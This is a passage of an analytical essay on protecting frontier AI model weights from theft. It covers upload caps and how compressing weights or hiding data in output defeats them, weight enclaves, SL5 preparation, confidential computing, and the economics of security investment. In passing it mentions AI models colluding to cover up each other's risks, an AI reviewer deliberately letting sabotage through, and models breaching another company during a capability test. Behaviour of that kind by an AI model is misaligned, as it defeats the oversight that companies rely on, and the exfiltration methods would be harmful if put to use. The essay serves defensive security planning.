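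This objection has some force, because companies had not widely adopted even RAND's seven priorities of 2024, which were cheaper and which RAND thought feasible within a year. The expense of more ambitious proposals therefore cannot be the whole reason for slow progress. Lack of money is not a convincing reason either. Bearman notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and that the developers have spent most of the capital they raised on computing power.

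Still, the two explanations are compatible. A modest measure can be cheap but unpopular with the people who would have to change their habits. A company with a real difficulty, rather than an excuse, should be able to say which measure causes it, how much time that measure takes, and what else would stop the same attacker. Saying that security must be "balanced" with innovation provides none of this information. Bearman asks companies to publish timelines and report on their progress, which would make excuses harder to sustain. He also says that attention to staff must not turn into lip service to security.

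Another objection is that organisations accept heavy burdens when they have to. Defence contractors already work with compartments and access lists. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Individual employees also respond to danger. In the 2014 study, 21 of the 118 interviewees said past incidents had affected how they saw the need for security. Adams and Sasse found that staff at the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, took exemplary care of their own passwords.

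A law or a frightening incident can get a company to adopt a costly measure it would otherwise have refused, so Bearman's claim is too strong if it means that costly proposals always stall. But incidents are a poor thing to rely on. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that policies written in response to past failures mainly protect against similar attacks. A company also can't get its weights back once somebody has copied them, so if it acts only after a theft, much of the damage will already be done.

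Compulsion doesn't stop people from working around rules either. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse mention a company that publicly threatens to dismiss anyone who breaks one of its main security rules. According to an unpublished study by one of the three, the company would have to dismiss half of its workforce every month if it acted on the threat. They give no data, but the example suggests how far enforcement can fall short of a rule. When a measure is compulsory, its burden may have less effect on whether a company adopts it and more on how well it works afterwards.

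Some threats also require measures that staff will dislike even when they are softened, and the workplace research is hardest to apply to frontier AI in these cases. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse recommend teaching employees about the risks and then trusting them to make their own decisions. That may suit an energy company that mostly worries about lost USB drives, but at an AI company, one employee who is careless or works for a foreign intelligence service might be enough to lose the weights. The interviewees in the 2013 study rarely considered that their actions might bring malware into the company. Employees who overlook that risk from ordinary criminals are unlikely to improvise a good defence against a state.

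Against attackers of that class, a company can't let its staff choose the rules, but it can learn from their complaints which rules take a lot of effort and stop hardly anyone. If the idea of a compliance budget is roughly right, dropping those rules would make people more willing to put up with the two-person rule or the search at the door. Explaining the purpose of a rule might also help. Beris, Beautement and Sasse analysed 93 interviews from two multinationals and found that security behaviour depends on emotion as well as on how well people understand the risks.

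### Evidence from AI companies

There is little evidence from inside frontier developers, and most of it is testimony. Thiergart based her remarks on her dealings with the companies and called her figures informal. The RAND studies rely on interviews and workshops with experts, whose judgements about cost do not measure how staff respond to a new rule.

The companies' published policies are more solid evidence because anyone can read them. They show that promises are often vague, but not why. A company might fear the cost, want to keep its plans from attackers, or not have decided yet.

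The security lapses that Bearman cites do not clearly support his claim about inertia. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic revealed information about its Mythos Preview model before the company intended, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of one of its products. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself. The first two lapses look like carelessness. The third might reflect a preference for convenience, but the reports do not show that anyone had proposed stricter access for contractors and met resistance.

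Nobody appears to have published a field study of how staff at a frontier developer cope with security rules. A company could learn a lot from records it probably already has, such as how long approvals take, how often people ask for exceptions, and how many copies of a model are found where they shouldn't be. Interviews would show more, but only if the company promised not to punish people for what they admitted, as the energy company did. Even then, it might not publish the results, because a list of employees' workarounds would be very useful to a spy.

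## Ways to lower the cost of strong security

Security measures are less burdensome when they apply to machines or a few people, without changing how everyone else works. Model weights suit such measures because they are very large and few people need to read them. Researchers have proposed several ways to take advantage of this, but each leaves something unprotected.

### Limiting how much data can leave

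An outbound bandwidth limit is a cap on how much data can leave a system per second, low enough that copying the weights would take too long. If the weights take up S bytes and the connection carries B bits per second, a thief who has the whole connection to himself needs

T = 8S / B

seconds, because a byte has eight bits. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes). At 10 gigabits per second, the thief has them in about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits he needs 18.5 days, and at 1 megabit 185 days. Yet even the 1-megabit connection carries about 30,000 tokens of text a second, at 4 bytes each. That would give 1,000 researchers 30 tokens a second each, which is faster than people read.

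A hardware cap on outgoing data works even if the company never notices the intruder, because someone who has taken over every computer behind the connection still can't send data faster than the hardware allows. Staff who only exchange text with the model would hardly notice the cap, so it adds little to the burden that security places on them.

Ryan Greenblatt worked out many of the details in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He estimated about a 25 percent chance that a company could use such limits, relatively cheaply, to make theft impossible without physically breaking into the data centre, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. These odds are rough, since he is not a security expert and wrote the post in about four hours.

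The main difficulty is that paying customers need the connection too. Greenblatt expected the lifetime output of a company's best model to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and perhaps about the same size. Newer estimates are less encouraging. Roy Rinberg, a researcher at Harvard, estimates in *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 terabyte. A cap that lets all this text through would delay a thief by about one day. One commenter put both numbers at 1 to 10 terabytes, counting the output of a single data centre. A cap may delay a thief somewhat longer than these figures suggest, because much of the text probably comes from cheaper models that need less protection.

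Weight theft is much harder to prevent when a company also sends users images and video, because these greatly increase its outgoing data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. A single image adds 12 million bits, fifty times as much, and half an hour of video adds 9 billion. The company can avoid some of this problem by running the language model on servers that send out only text and producing images and video elsewhere.

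A thief can also shrink the weights before sending them. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately, while a thief can accept more damage and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues claim that this lets a thief compress the weights 16 to 100 times, which could cut a theft from months to days. They ran their main tests on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, and did not fully evaluate the larger model behind their most extreme results. The table applies their range to the 2-terabyte example.

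| Connection speed | Text it carries per second | Time for full weights | Shrunk 16 times | Shrunk 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 310 million tokens | 27 minutes | 100 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 310,000 tokens | 18.5 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 31,000 tokens | 185 days | 11.6 days | 1.9 days |

The company can respond by compressing the text it sends to customers and lowering the cap to match. In Greenblatt's scheme, a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate runs on both sides of the connection. It predicts each next token, so the strong model only has to transmit what the weaker one would have got wrong. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations. With a small model tuned to the topic, they reduced the text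 to about a tenth of its size. On maths and coding problems, they reduced it to about 3 percent by also asking the strong model to rewrite its answers more briefly.

The two kinds of compression nearly cancel out. Compressing the text tenfold would extend Rinberg's one day to ten, but a thief who compresses the weights sixteenfold would cut that to 15 hours. The thief would have trouble using the whole connection, though, because customers would complain if they received nothing. Brown and colleagues assume he can hide stolen data in at most a tenth of the output, which would extend the 15 hours to about six days. That gives a good security team time to react if it notices the theft early enough.

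Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method, modelled on the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, attempts a problem and then asks the much stronger Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Only Opus's answers need to be transmitted, which takes 10 bits instead of the thousands needed for a full response. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones.

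These results are weaker than they sound. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most of the tests, and on one set of competition maths problems it did better. Most of the improvement therefore came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus could also see the correct solutions while answering, which it could not do with a real customer. The 72 percent comes from only twelve problems. Rinberg says the method is not ready for production.

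Bandwidth limits therefore protect a model best when it has few users and they mostly need text. That describes many internally deployed models but few commercial ones. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft makes the same assumption, and calls for other controls where the weights are not much larger than the output that has to leave.

Even a perfect bandwidth limit leaves a lot exposed. An algorithmic insight may fit into a few lines of text, an insider can carry out a drive, and an intruder can use the model without copying it. In the April 2026 incident with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, contractors obtained a key that let their programs query the model, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They had access for about two weeks, with no filter to block dangerous biology questions. Nobody took any weights, so a bandwidth limit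 would not have prevented this.

Some measures against weight theft add little overhead. Brown and colleagues hid a label in a model's weights that records where and when the company made that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, though they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The label can't stop a theft, but the company can use it to identify which data centre to investigate. They also trained the weights to resist compression, but this made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder.

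### Strict rules for a small part of the network

A weight enclave applies the strictest security rules only to the few machines that hold the model weights, so staff who don't need the weights can work on a less restricted network. Suppose the strict rules take up a third of a researcher's time. If they apply to all 1,000 researchers, the company loses the equivalent of 333 people, but if only 100 of them need the weights, it loses 33. The benefit is smaller if the other 900 spend much of their time waiting for those 100 to finish a training run.

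The design works better if the company arranges its systems so that less data has to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting systems that need large volumes of model output inside the enclave and sending out only summaries. Alternatively, the protected model could write a high-level plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside could carry it out. The plan might be a few pages long, while the experiment could produce terabytes of data that never have to enter the enclave.

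In the SL5 draft, even the outer network has no connection to the internet, and people can reach it only from hardened rooms. A company that wants most of its researchers to keep their ordinary offices would have to put the enclave inside an ordinary corporate network, and would then fall short of SL5. This would still make the weights much harder to steal, but the company's code, documents, research results and most of its algorithmic insights would remain on the ordinary network.

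A thief might also get around the enclave's boundary by combining several operations that the enclave allows individually but that together leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They consider it promising to restrict the enclave to programs verified not to leak data, alone or in combination, but this could make the software harder to build.

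### More protection for the riskiest internal models

A company can also save money by deciding which models need the strictest security. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Theo Bearman proposes "differential security" for frontier developers. Each developer would identify the internal models that pose more risk than its best public model and protect them to a higher standard by default. He wants that standard to stop at least the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

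This requires an inventory, because a company can't protect a model it has lost track of. An automated check would then sort every internal model and decide which ones need a full evaluation. The risk assessment would consider:

- what the model can do, and how it differs from the version it was made from;
- which internal systems it can reach, such as those that train other models;
- what a thief could do with it;
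- what harm it could cause if someone tampered with it or it acted against the company.

Bearman wants companies to judge a model by what it could do if someone changed its safeguards, training or access, as well as by what it does now. A small model that researchers have trained to cheat at simple puzzles might pass the automated check and need nothing more. An unreleased model that writes research code and can start training runs would need a full evaluation, even if it had behaved well so far.

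The companies could use AI for the sorting, but Bearman warns that models might collude, for instance if one covers up another's risks. Outsiders would also need a detailed inventory to check the results. Anthropic published an inventory in February 2026, but it appears to group internal variants under the name of the public model they came from, so readers can't tell from it whether a version without safeguards gets better protection than the one on sale.

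Differential security achieves little when the internal model is just the public one without its safeguards. A thief can steal the public model's less protected weights and then remove the safeguards, as Jeffrey Ladish's group removed those of Llama 2. The proposal makes most sense for models that are more capable than anything the company sells, or that have special training in a field such as hacking.

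These may be the models that researchers use most. If half of a company's experiments use its best model, strict rules for that model will slow much of the company down. Even so, Bearman's approach would let the company try the rules on a few models before imposing them everywhere. It could start with specialised models that only a small team uses, and learn how long approvals take before hundreds of people need them.

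### Preparing for SL5 without switching it on

The SL5 Task Force wants to give developers "optionality", meaning that they do the slow preparations early so they can switch SL5 on quickly if they need it. A company would commission shielded rooms and press chipmakers for security features now, while its researchers could go on working much as before. It would spend part of the money early but put off most of the slowdown in its research and the resulting drop in its chance of leading the field.

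Preparing for SL5 in advance is like buying insurance. It is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance that the company will need SL5 multiplied by the benefit of having it within months of the decision instead of years. With an invented cost of $1 billion and a 20 percent chance of needing SL5, that benefit would have to exceed $5 billion, which is less than 1 percent of what investors thought OpenAI was worth in March 2026. The preparations also have some value if the company never activates SL5, because a well-built room or a more secure chip improves security at lower levels too. On the website of the think tank IFP, Nevo likewise argues that each part of the proposed national effort would help on its own.

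The Task Force has not settled on one target for the speed of activation. Thiergart and colleagues give six months in the draft standard. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has hosted the project, gives three to six months in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* and one to three months in its profile *Lisa Thiergart*. The difference matters because models will keep improving during activation. Bearman cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. On that trend, they would nearly triple in six months. If activation took that long, a company that waited until it had a dangerous model would spend six months without SL5 while its models became more dangerous. To avoid that, it would have to start activation based on a forecast, when many of its staff still saw no need for the new rules.

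People may also be harder to hold in reserve than buildings. A shielded room can stand empty for two years, but hundreds of researchers can't quickly learn to work without the internet, and vetting them takes time. A company could reduce the risk of delay by vetting volunteers early and having one team work under the full rules for a month each year. Without such practice, its claim that it could activate SL5 in six months would be hard to believe.

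The Task Force plans to test its designs. Lisa Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research programme where she is a mentor. The mock-ups could provide some of the measurements the draft lacks, such as how long a researcher waits for a code check. But the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present path, developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The slow preparations therefore have to start before the costs are fully known.

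### Encrypting the weights outside the chip

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect them better at that stage. The weights stay encrypted as they travel to the AI chip, and the chip gives access only to approved programs. The owner of the data centre, or an intruder who controls its main computers, should not be able to read the weights. Researchers who only use the model would notice little change except slower answers.

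The size of the slowdown is uncertain. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the extra delay when running models at about 10 to 20 percent, but this range comes from earlier work, not the paper's own measurements. If training slowed by the same amount, a company would fall three to six weeks behind an otherwise equal rival, assuming that computing power keeps growing fivefold a year. That is a small delay by the standards of SL5, but the estimate may not hold for training across thousands of chips.

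According to Jain and colleagues, most companies run their models without this protection because of the delay. The protection also has to cover every machine involved, so a single older server can break it. The biggest gap is in the chip's memory, where current products leave the weights unencrypted. These products restrict which programs can read the memory, but someone with physical access and the right instruments might read it directly. The chipmakers don't claim to stop physical attacks, which a state attacker might well attempt.

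Jain and colleagues built a cheaper, partial defence that uses only software. It scatters the weights across the chip's memory, so that someone who copies the raw contents gets jumbled fragments. They report almost no loss of speed. However, the serving software has to know where each fragment is, so a thief who takes over the computer running it can find out too. They accurately describe the method as a way to make theft more expensive.

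In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked possible improvements. They placed confidential computing fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, but neither was among the six they considered most cost-effective. That fits the history so far of the technology, which is promising but takes years of work with chipmakers.

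### AI security staff and shared tools

Some security work is expensive only because people have to do it. Suppose 1,000 researchers each submit five programs a day to a weight enclave, and a person needs half an hour to check each one. The company would need more than 300 full-time reviewers. If AI systems checked every program and passed 2 percent to human reviewers, six or seven reviewers would be enough. The researchers would also get answers in minutes instead of days.

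AI systems can also search a company's own software for weaknesses. IFP's version of Nevo's proposal says that leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code, far more than people could read. Thiergart mentioned in her 2025 talk that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Models have improved a lot since then.

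Attackers have similar tools. Bearman writes that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it has shrunk from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A company may therefore need AI systems doing security work just to maintain its present level of protection. The company also gives these systems wide access to its code, which makes them valuable targets and potential insider threats. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the AI programmer could miss the same mistakes or deliberately let sabotage through. Using a different model and having people inspect a random sample would help, though the human inspection would add back some of the cost.

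Shared tools spread the cost over several companies. Bearman wants developers to fund security research and release suitable results openly, such as tools that check purchased software for tampering. In the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, an open collection of trusted tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. Specifications for top-level red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a system to test it, came second. These results warrant some caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, and Irregular's researchers helped design the study. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

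Attackers can also study a shared tool, and a flaw in it could affect every company that uses it. Each company would still have to do the slow work of fitting security into its own systems. But a small developer would save a lot by not having to write everything itself.

### Asking staff what they can work with

A company can often choose between several measures against the same attack, and its staff know better than its security team which would disrupt their work least. The staff surveys Bearman proposes could collect this knowledge. He also suggests counselling, ethics advisers and flexible working for the teams under the most pressure.

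The SL5 draft allows secure offices in places such as San Francisco, so engineers don't have to move to the desert, which Thiergart said none of them want to do. The company has to pay for more shielded rooms and encryption devices, but it can keep people who would otherwise leave. Thiergart also considers many foreign engineers irreplaceable, and therefore wants new forms of vetting instead of a rule that only US citizens may work on frontier models.

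Surveys work best when they offer a real choice, because a company learns very little by asking "Would you like more security?" It would learn more by asking interpretability researchers whether they would rather submit signed programs from their own desks or work interactively in an isolated room twice a week. If the security team thinks the two options are about equally safe, the researchers should decide.

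Most staff have no way of knowing how dangerous the attackers are, so they should not be the ones to decide it. They may object most to searches and travel reports, which are among the few defences against a colleague who is being bribed or blackmailed. A spy within the company could also answer a staff survey on security. The company therefore has to set the level of protection first, then consult staff about how to reach it.

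### Whether cheap measures are enough

One possible objection is that these cheap measures will leave companies stuck at SL3 or SL4, short of SL5. The measures can look impressive in a public report, so managers might feel they have dealt with security and lose interest in the expensive part. Even an excellent bandwidth limit doesn't compensate for unvetted staff. Thiergart also argues that SL5, unlike the lower levels, needs industry and government to work together, which software can't replace.

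The objection is right about the most capable attackers. Even all of these measures together would not justify claiming that a company can withstand a state's top-priority operation. But leading developers have not clearly reached even SL3, and there are many more criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees than states that can mount such an operation. State agencies also have to choose their targets, and a company that stops their SL4-class operations forces them to use one of their few SL5-class ones.

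Some cheap measures lead to stronger security later, and others don't. A bandwidth limit in hardware is already part of the SL5 draft, a small enclave can become a stricter one as better chips arrive, and an accurate inventory is useful at every level. But scattering weights in memory is a stopgap that a company would probably replace later. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes its bandwidth controls as "preliminary" and lists them among more than 100 measures aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. That is a sensible place to start if the company has ordered the hardware that comes next. Otherwise, the objection is probably correct, because SL5 will still be years away when the company decides it needs it.

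## How much security a single company has reason to buy

A developer that cared only about its own profits and had no competitors would keep spending on security until another dollar of protection saved it less than a dollar in expected losses. It would usually spend too little from everyone else's point of view, because it would ignore the harm that a theft does to other people.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

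Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. The potential loss, L, is what a breach would cost the company, multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. Spending an amount z lowers this chance to S(z, v). The company should choose the z that minimises

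S(z, v) × L + z,

which is the remaining expected loss plus the money spent.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of money removes it completely. They studied two families of formulas with these properties:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1),

where α and β describe how much protection the money buys. For both, they proved that the best spending is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of vL, the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing. Often it is much less. With β = 1 in the first formula, for example, it never exceeds 25 percent.

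Under the second formula, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the company may do best to leave it unprotected. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, where L is $400,000, security is worth buying only if the vulnerability lies between about 10 and 70 percent. They give the case of a company trying to sell one of its divisions, where the news can leak from so many people that watching them all would cost too much. Some algorithmic insights are probably like this, which is another reason to protect them less strongly than the weights.

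The 37 percent limit doesn't hold for every formula. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson found formulas that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending up to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the figure could get arbitrarily close to 100 percent. His examples describe threats that a large enough sum removes almost entirely, which makes the last dollars more valuable. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), later work proved that the limit holds whenever S is "log-convex" in z, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the one before.

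Security against a state may well not meet this condition. Because a single weak spot can undo the rest, a company might close nine of ten gaps and see the risk fall sharply only when it closes the last. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that spending has no large fixed costs, but a shielded building gives no protection until it is finished. So 37 percent is not a reliable ceiling for SL5. Depending on the fixed costs, the right amount could be higher or zero.

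### A worked example

Take the first formula with β = 1, v = 0.5 and α = 10 per $1 billion, so that the first $100 million of spending halves the risk. Suppose somebody is certain to attempt a theft, and a successful one would cost the company $10 billion. The best spending, in billions of dollars, is

z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α = (√50 − 1) / 10 ≈ 0.61.

This leaves a 7.1 percent risk of theft.

If the theft would also do $90 billion of harm to other people, the total loss would be $100 billion. The best level of spending for everyone combined would then rise to about $2.1 billion, and the risk would fall to 2.2 percent. The extra $1.5 billion would prevent $4.8 billion of expected harm, but only about $0.5 billion of that harm would have fallen on the company, so spending it would leave the company about $1 billion worse off.

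The mismatch is worse when protection is expensive. The table also includes a case with α = 0.1, where the company must spend $10 billion to halve the risk.

| Cost of halving the risk | Whose losses count | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The company's ($10 billion) | $0.61 billion | 7.1% |
| $100 million | Everybody's ($100 billion) | $2.1 billion | 2.2% |
| $10 billion | The company's ($10 billion) | Nothing | 50% |
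| $10 billion | Everybody's ($100 billion) | $12.4 billion | 22% |

When protection is this expensive, the first dollar a company spends on it saves only 50 cents, so the company has no reason to spend anything. Keeping weights off laptops probably resembles the cheap case, and reaching SL5, the top security level, the expensive one. So a profit-seeking company could have good reason to invest in the lower levels and none to invest in SL5.

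These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published a measurement of how quickly spending reduces the risk of weight theft, and the harm to others is even harder to estimate. Gordon and Loeb say their model doesn't cover national assets or catastrophic losses, because people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. The rows that count everybody's losses may therefore understate what a government would want the company to spend.

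Another simplification is that the chance of an attack stays the same whatever the company does. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) lets the attacker respond to the defences. Depending on the costs, the company's best choice may then be to spend nothing extra, to spend enough that the attacker gives up, or to spend something and accept continued attacks. If deterrence is possible, strong security is worth more than the table shows. But a state that badly wants a frontier model may keep trying long after an ordinary criminal would have stopped.

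### Harm that falls on others

The same problem exists with ordinary computers. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computers, but are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop somebody using those computers to attack Amazon. Anderson and Moore compare network insecurity to air pollution, because people who connect insecure machines to the internet don't bear the full consequences.

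Other companies have already suffered from security failures at AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's system while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. The models reached the internet through a flaw in a third company's software, so the incident involved two firms besides OpenAI. In October, criminals stole billing information and customer data from Fireworks, which supplies AI tools to more than 10,000 customers. The software company Notion then announced that the breaches had affected some of its own customers, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

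The theft of a frontier model could be much worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that give developers a reason to release models safely. If a thief used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital would bear most of the damage, and the developer would have little financial reason to prevent the attack unless courts would hold the developer liable.

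### Secrets that several companies hold

Security is also worth less to a company if a thief can get the same thing elsewhere. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) gives the example of an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

In their example, two airlines each decide whether to screen bags. Screening costs 185, and a bombing costs the victim 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of a bombing from its own bags and a 10 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. If the other airline screens, screening saves 200 in expected losses, so it is worth the price. If the other airline doesn't screen, a bomb it passes on may destroy the plane anyway, so screening saves only 180 and isn't worth the price.

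Either both airlines will screen or neither will, and in either case neither gains by changing course alone. Each airline's expected cost is 280 when neither screens and 185 when both do. They can therefore get stuck at the higher cost, even if they aren't competing for passengers.

The problem gets worse with more companies if one leak can hurt them all. A bomb explodes only once, so an airline that screens still saves 181 when nine others don't. A computer virus can spread to every machine on a network, so with the same probabilities, protecting one of ten computers saves only about 77 when the other nine are unprotected. Kunreuther and Heal show that this saving approaches zero as the network grows.

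A company has less reason to protect an algorithmic insight that its rivals also know. If five companies know the same trick for training models, a spy can steal it from any of them, and all five then lose their advantage over the spy's employer. Suppose each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of losing the secret. The fifth company's precautions then make a difference only if all four keep it, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening.

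Weights are less exposed to this problem because each company's are different, but a thief who just wants a very capable model might accept any of the leading ones. Rivals can also learn from a product without breaking in, and the more they can learn this way, the less a company gains by securing its weights. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that US officials accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT to copy some of their abilities. It is unclear how much distillation contributed to the abilities of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model.

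Sometimes interdependence gives a company more reason to protect itself. Kunreuther and Heal describe a burglar alarm with a sign outside, which sends the burglar to the next house. If a spy would accept any frontier model, a company that is visibly harder to rob than the others benefits in the same way. The public gains much less, because the spy may still get a model. When protection is hidden, most of the benefit can go to others. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a concealed device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it helps protect all cars, and the owners who install it receive less than a tenth of the total benefit.

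### Security that buyers cannot see

Customers and investors could encourage better security by favouring the companies that have it, but they can't easily tell which companies those are. Anderson explains the consequences with the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will at first offer $2,000, the average value. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only the bad ones stay on the market, and the price drops to $1,000.

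Keeping a model's weights in a secure enclave doesn't improve its answers, and a careless AI developer can claim to take security as seriously as a careful one. Customers who can't tell the difference won't pay more for the safer company's model, and that company's investors will mainly notice the higher costs.

A certificate helps only if the inspector is trustworthy. Anderson describes a scheme in which sellers of security products paid for their own evaluations, which gave them a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator. He was involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. Independent audits might avoid this problem.

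Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that the comparison with used cars assumes sellers know what they are selling. In research that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned, nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. If sellers are as ignorant as buyers, asking them to disclose more will not help much.

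This objection is probably at least partly right about frontier developers. As Jeffrey Ladish points out, state hackers are much better than the best testers a company can hire, and they can break the law, for example by planting a spy among the staff. AI developers also lack the classified information about threats that governments have. A developer may therefore have only a vague idea of its own v, and its managers could mistakenly believe that they have bought enough security.

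Markets seem to produce better security when customers notice the failures. Ladish recalls that Windows computers in the early 2000s constantly suffered from pop-ups and malware, and says that Microsoft, Google and Apple have since put a lot of effort into making software more secure. Pressure from annoyed customers probably contributed. The theft of a model's weights would not annoy customers in the same way, because the original model would keep working as before.

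### Why companies still buy some

Even a selfish company has good reasons to protect its weights. They are expensive property, and the company's value depends partly on selling something that others can't. If a theft reduced OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion by 5 percent, investors would lose about $43 billion. If the company in the table faced a private loss of that size, it would have reason to spend about $4.6 billion even on the expensive kind of protection, instead of nothing.

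The real loss might be much smaller. The company would keep its own copy of the model, many customers would refuse to buy from a thief, and the stolen model would lose much of its value once a better one appeared. A foreign intelligence service might use the model secretly and take no customers away. How much security a company has reason to buy depends heavily on which of these outcomes its managers expect.

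Customers and governments can add to the pressure. A bank or a defence ministry will want to know how an AI company protects confidential data before handing any over, and some of the same measures protect model weights. According to Business Standard, the US government considered limiting foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, but held off after the company added more guardrails. Those guardrails limit what a model will do rather than protect it from theft, but a similar threat to sales could make weight security profitable too.

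Companies also have motives besides profit. Ladish thinks most people and most companies don't want bad things to happen. By early 2024 Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people, and the company planned to double it again. Commercial interest and concern about dangerous models could both explain this growth.

Ladish expects existing incentives to be strong enough for SL3, and perhaps for SL4 at some companies, but not for SL5. The ratings that put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below are consistent with his view, though they could also reflect how long the work takes. Commercial interest doesn't guarantee even SL3. Nvidia had plenty to lose and could easily have afforded better protection, yet in 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole its source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. Ladish describes the group as not far from a bunch of teenagers, and they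 first got in by deceiving people.

Ladish's doubts about SL5 are reasonable but depend on the numbers. Suppose SL5 cost a company $10 billion a year and reduced its yearly chance of a theft by 40 percentage points. It would pay for itself if a theft cost the company more than $25 billion, which is possible for a business worth hundreds of billions. If SL5 also slowed the company's research, that threshold would be higher, perhaps by a lot. Still, a company that expected a theft to ruin it might want SL5 for selfish reasons, provided it believed that SL5 would stop a determined state. Some of RAND's experts doubted that it would.

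## How competition pushes security down

Strong security causes delays, and a company with a rival can also lose its chance of leading the field because of them. This can start a race to the bottom, in which companies weaken their security to avoid falling behind.

### A two-company example

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses strong or ordinary security. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one chooses strong security, it works more slowly, so its chance falls to 35 percent and its rival's rises to 65. A theft from either company hurts both, perhaps because the thief sells a cheap copy or customers lose trust in the whole industry. Each company's expected loss from theft is 5 if both choose strong security, 15 if only one does, and 25 if neither does.

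A company's payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus its expected loss from theft.

| | Rival has strong security | Rival has ordinary security |
|---|---|---|
| Company has strong security | 50 − 5 = 45 | 35 − 15 = 20 |
| Company has ordinary security | 65 − 15 = 50 | 50 − 25 = 25 |

Ordinary security gives the company 50 instead of 45 if its rival chooses strong security, and 25 instead of 20 if its rival also chooses ordinary security. Since ordinary security is better whatever the rival does, both companies choose it and get 25 each, although they would get 45 each if both chose strong security. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or misjudges the danger.

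If two rival companies both adopt strong security, the slowdown doesn't put either behind the other. A company that says it would fall too far behind by adopting strong security alone may be right, but it may still be able to adopt it if its rival does too. However, a third company that kept ordinary security could overtake them both.

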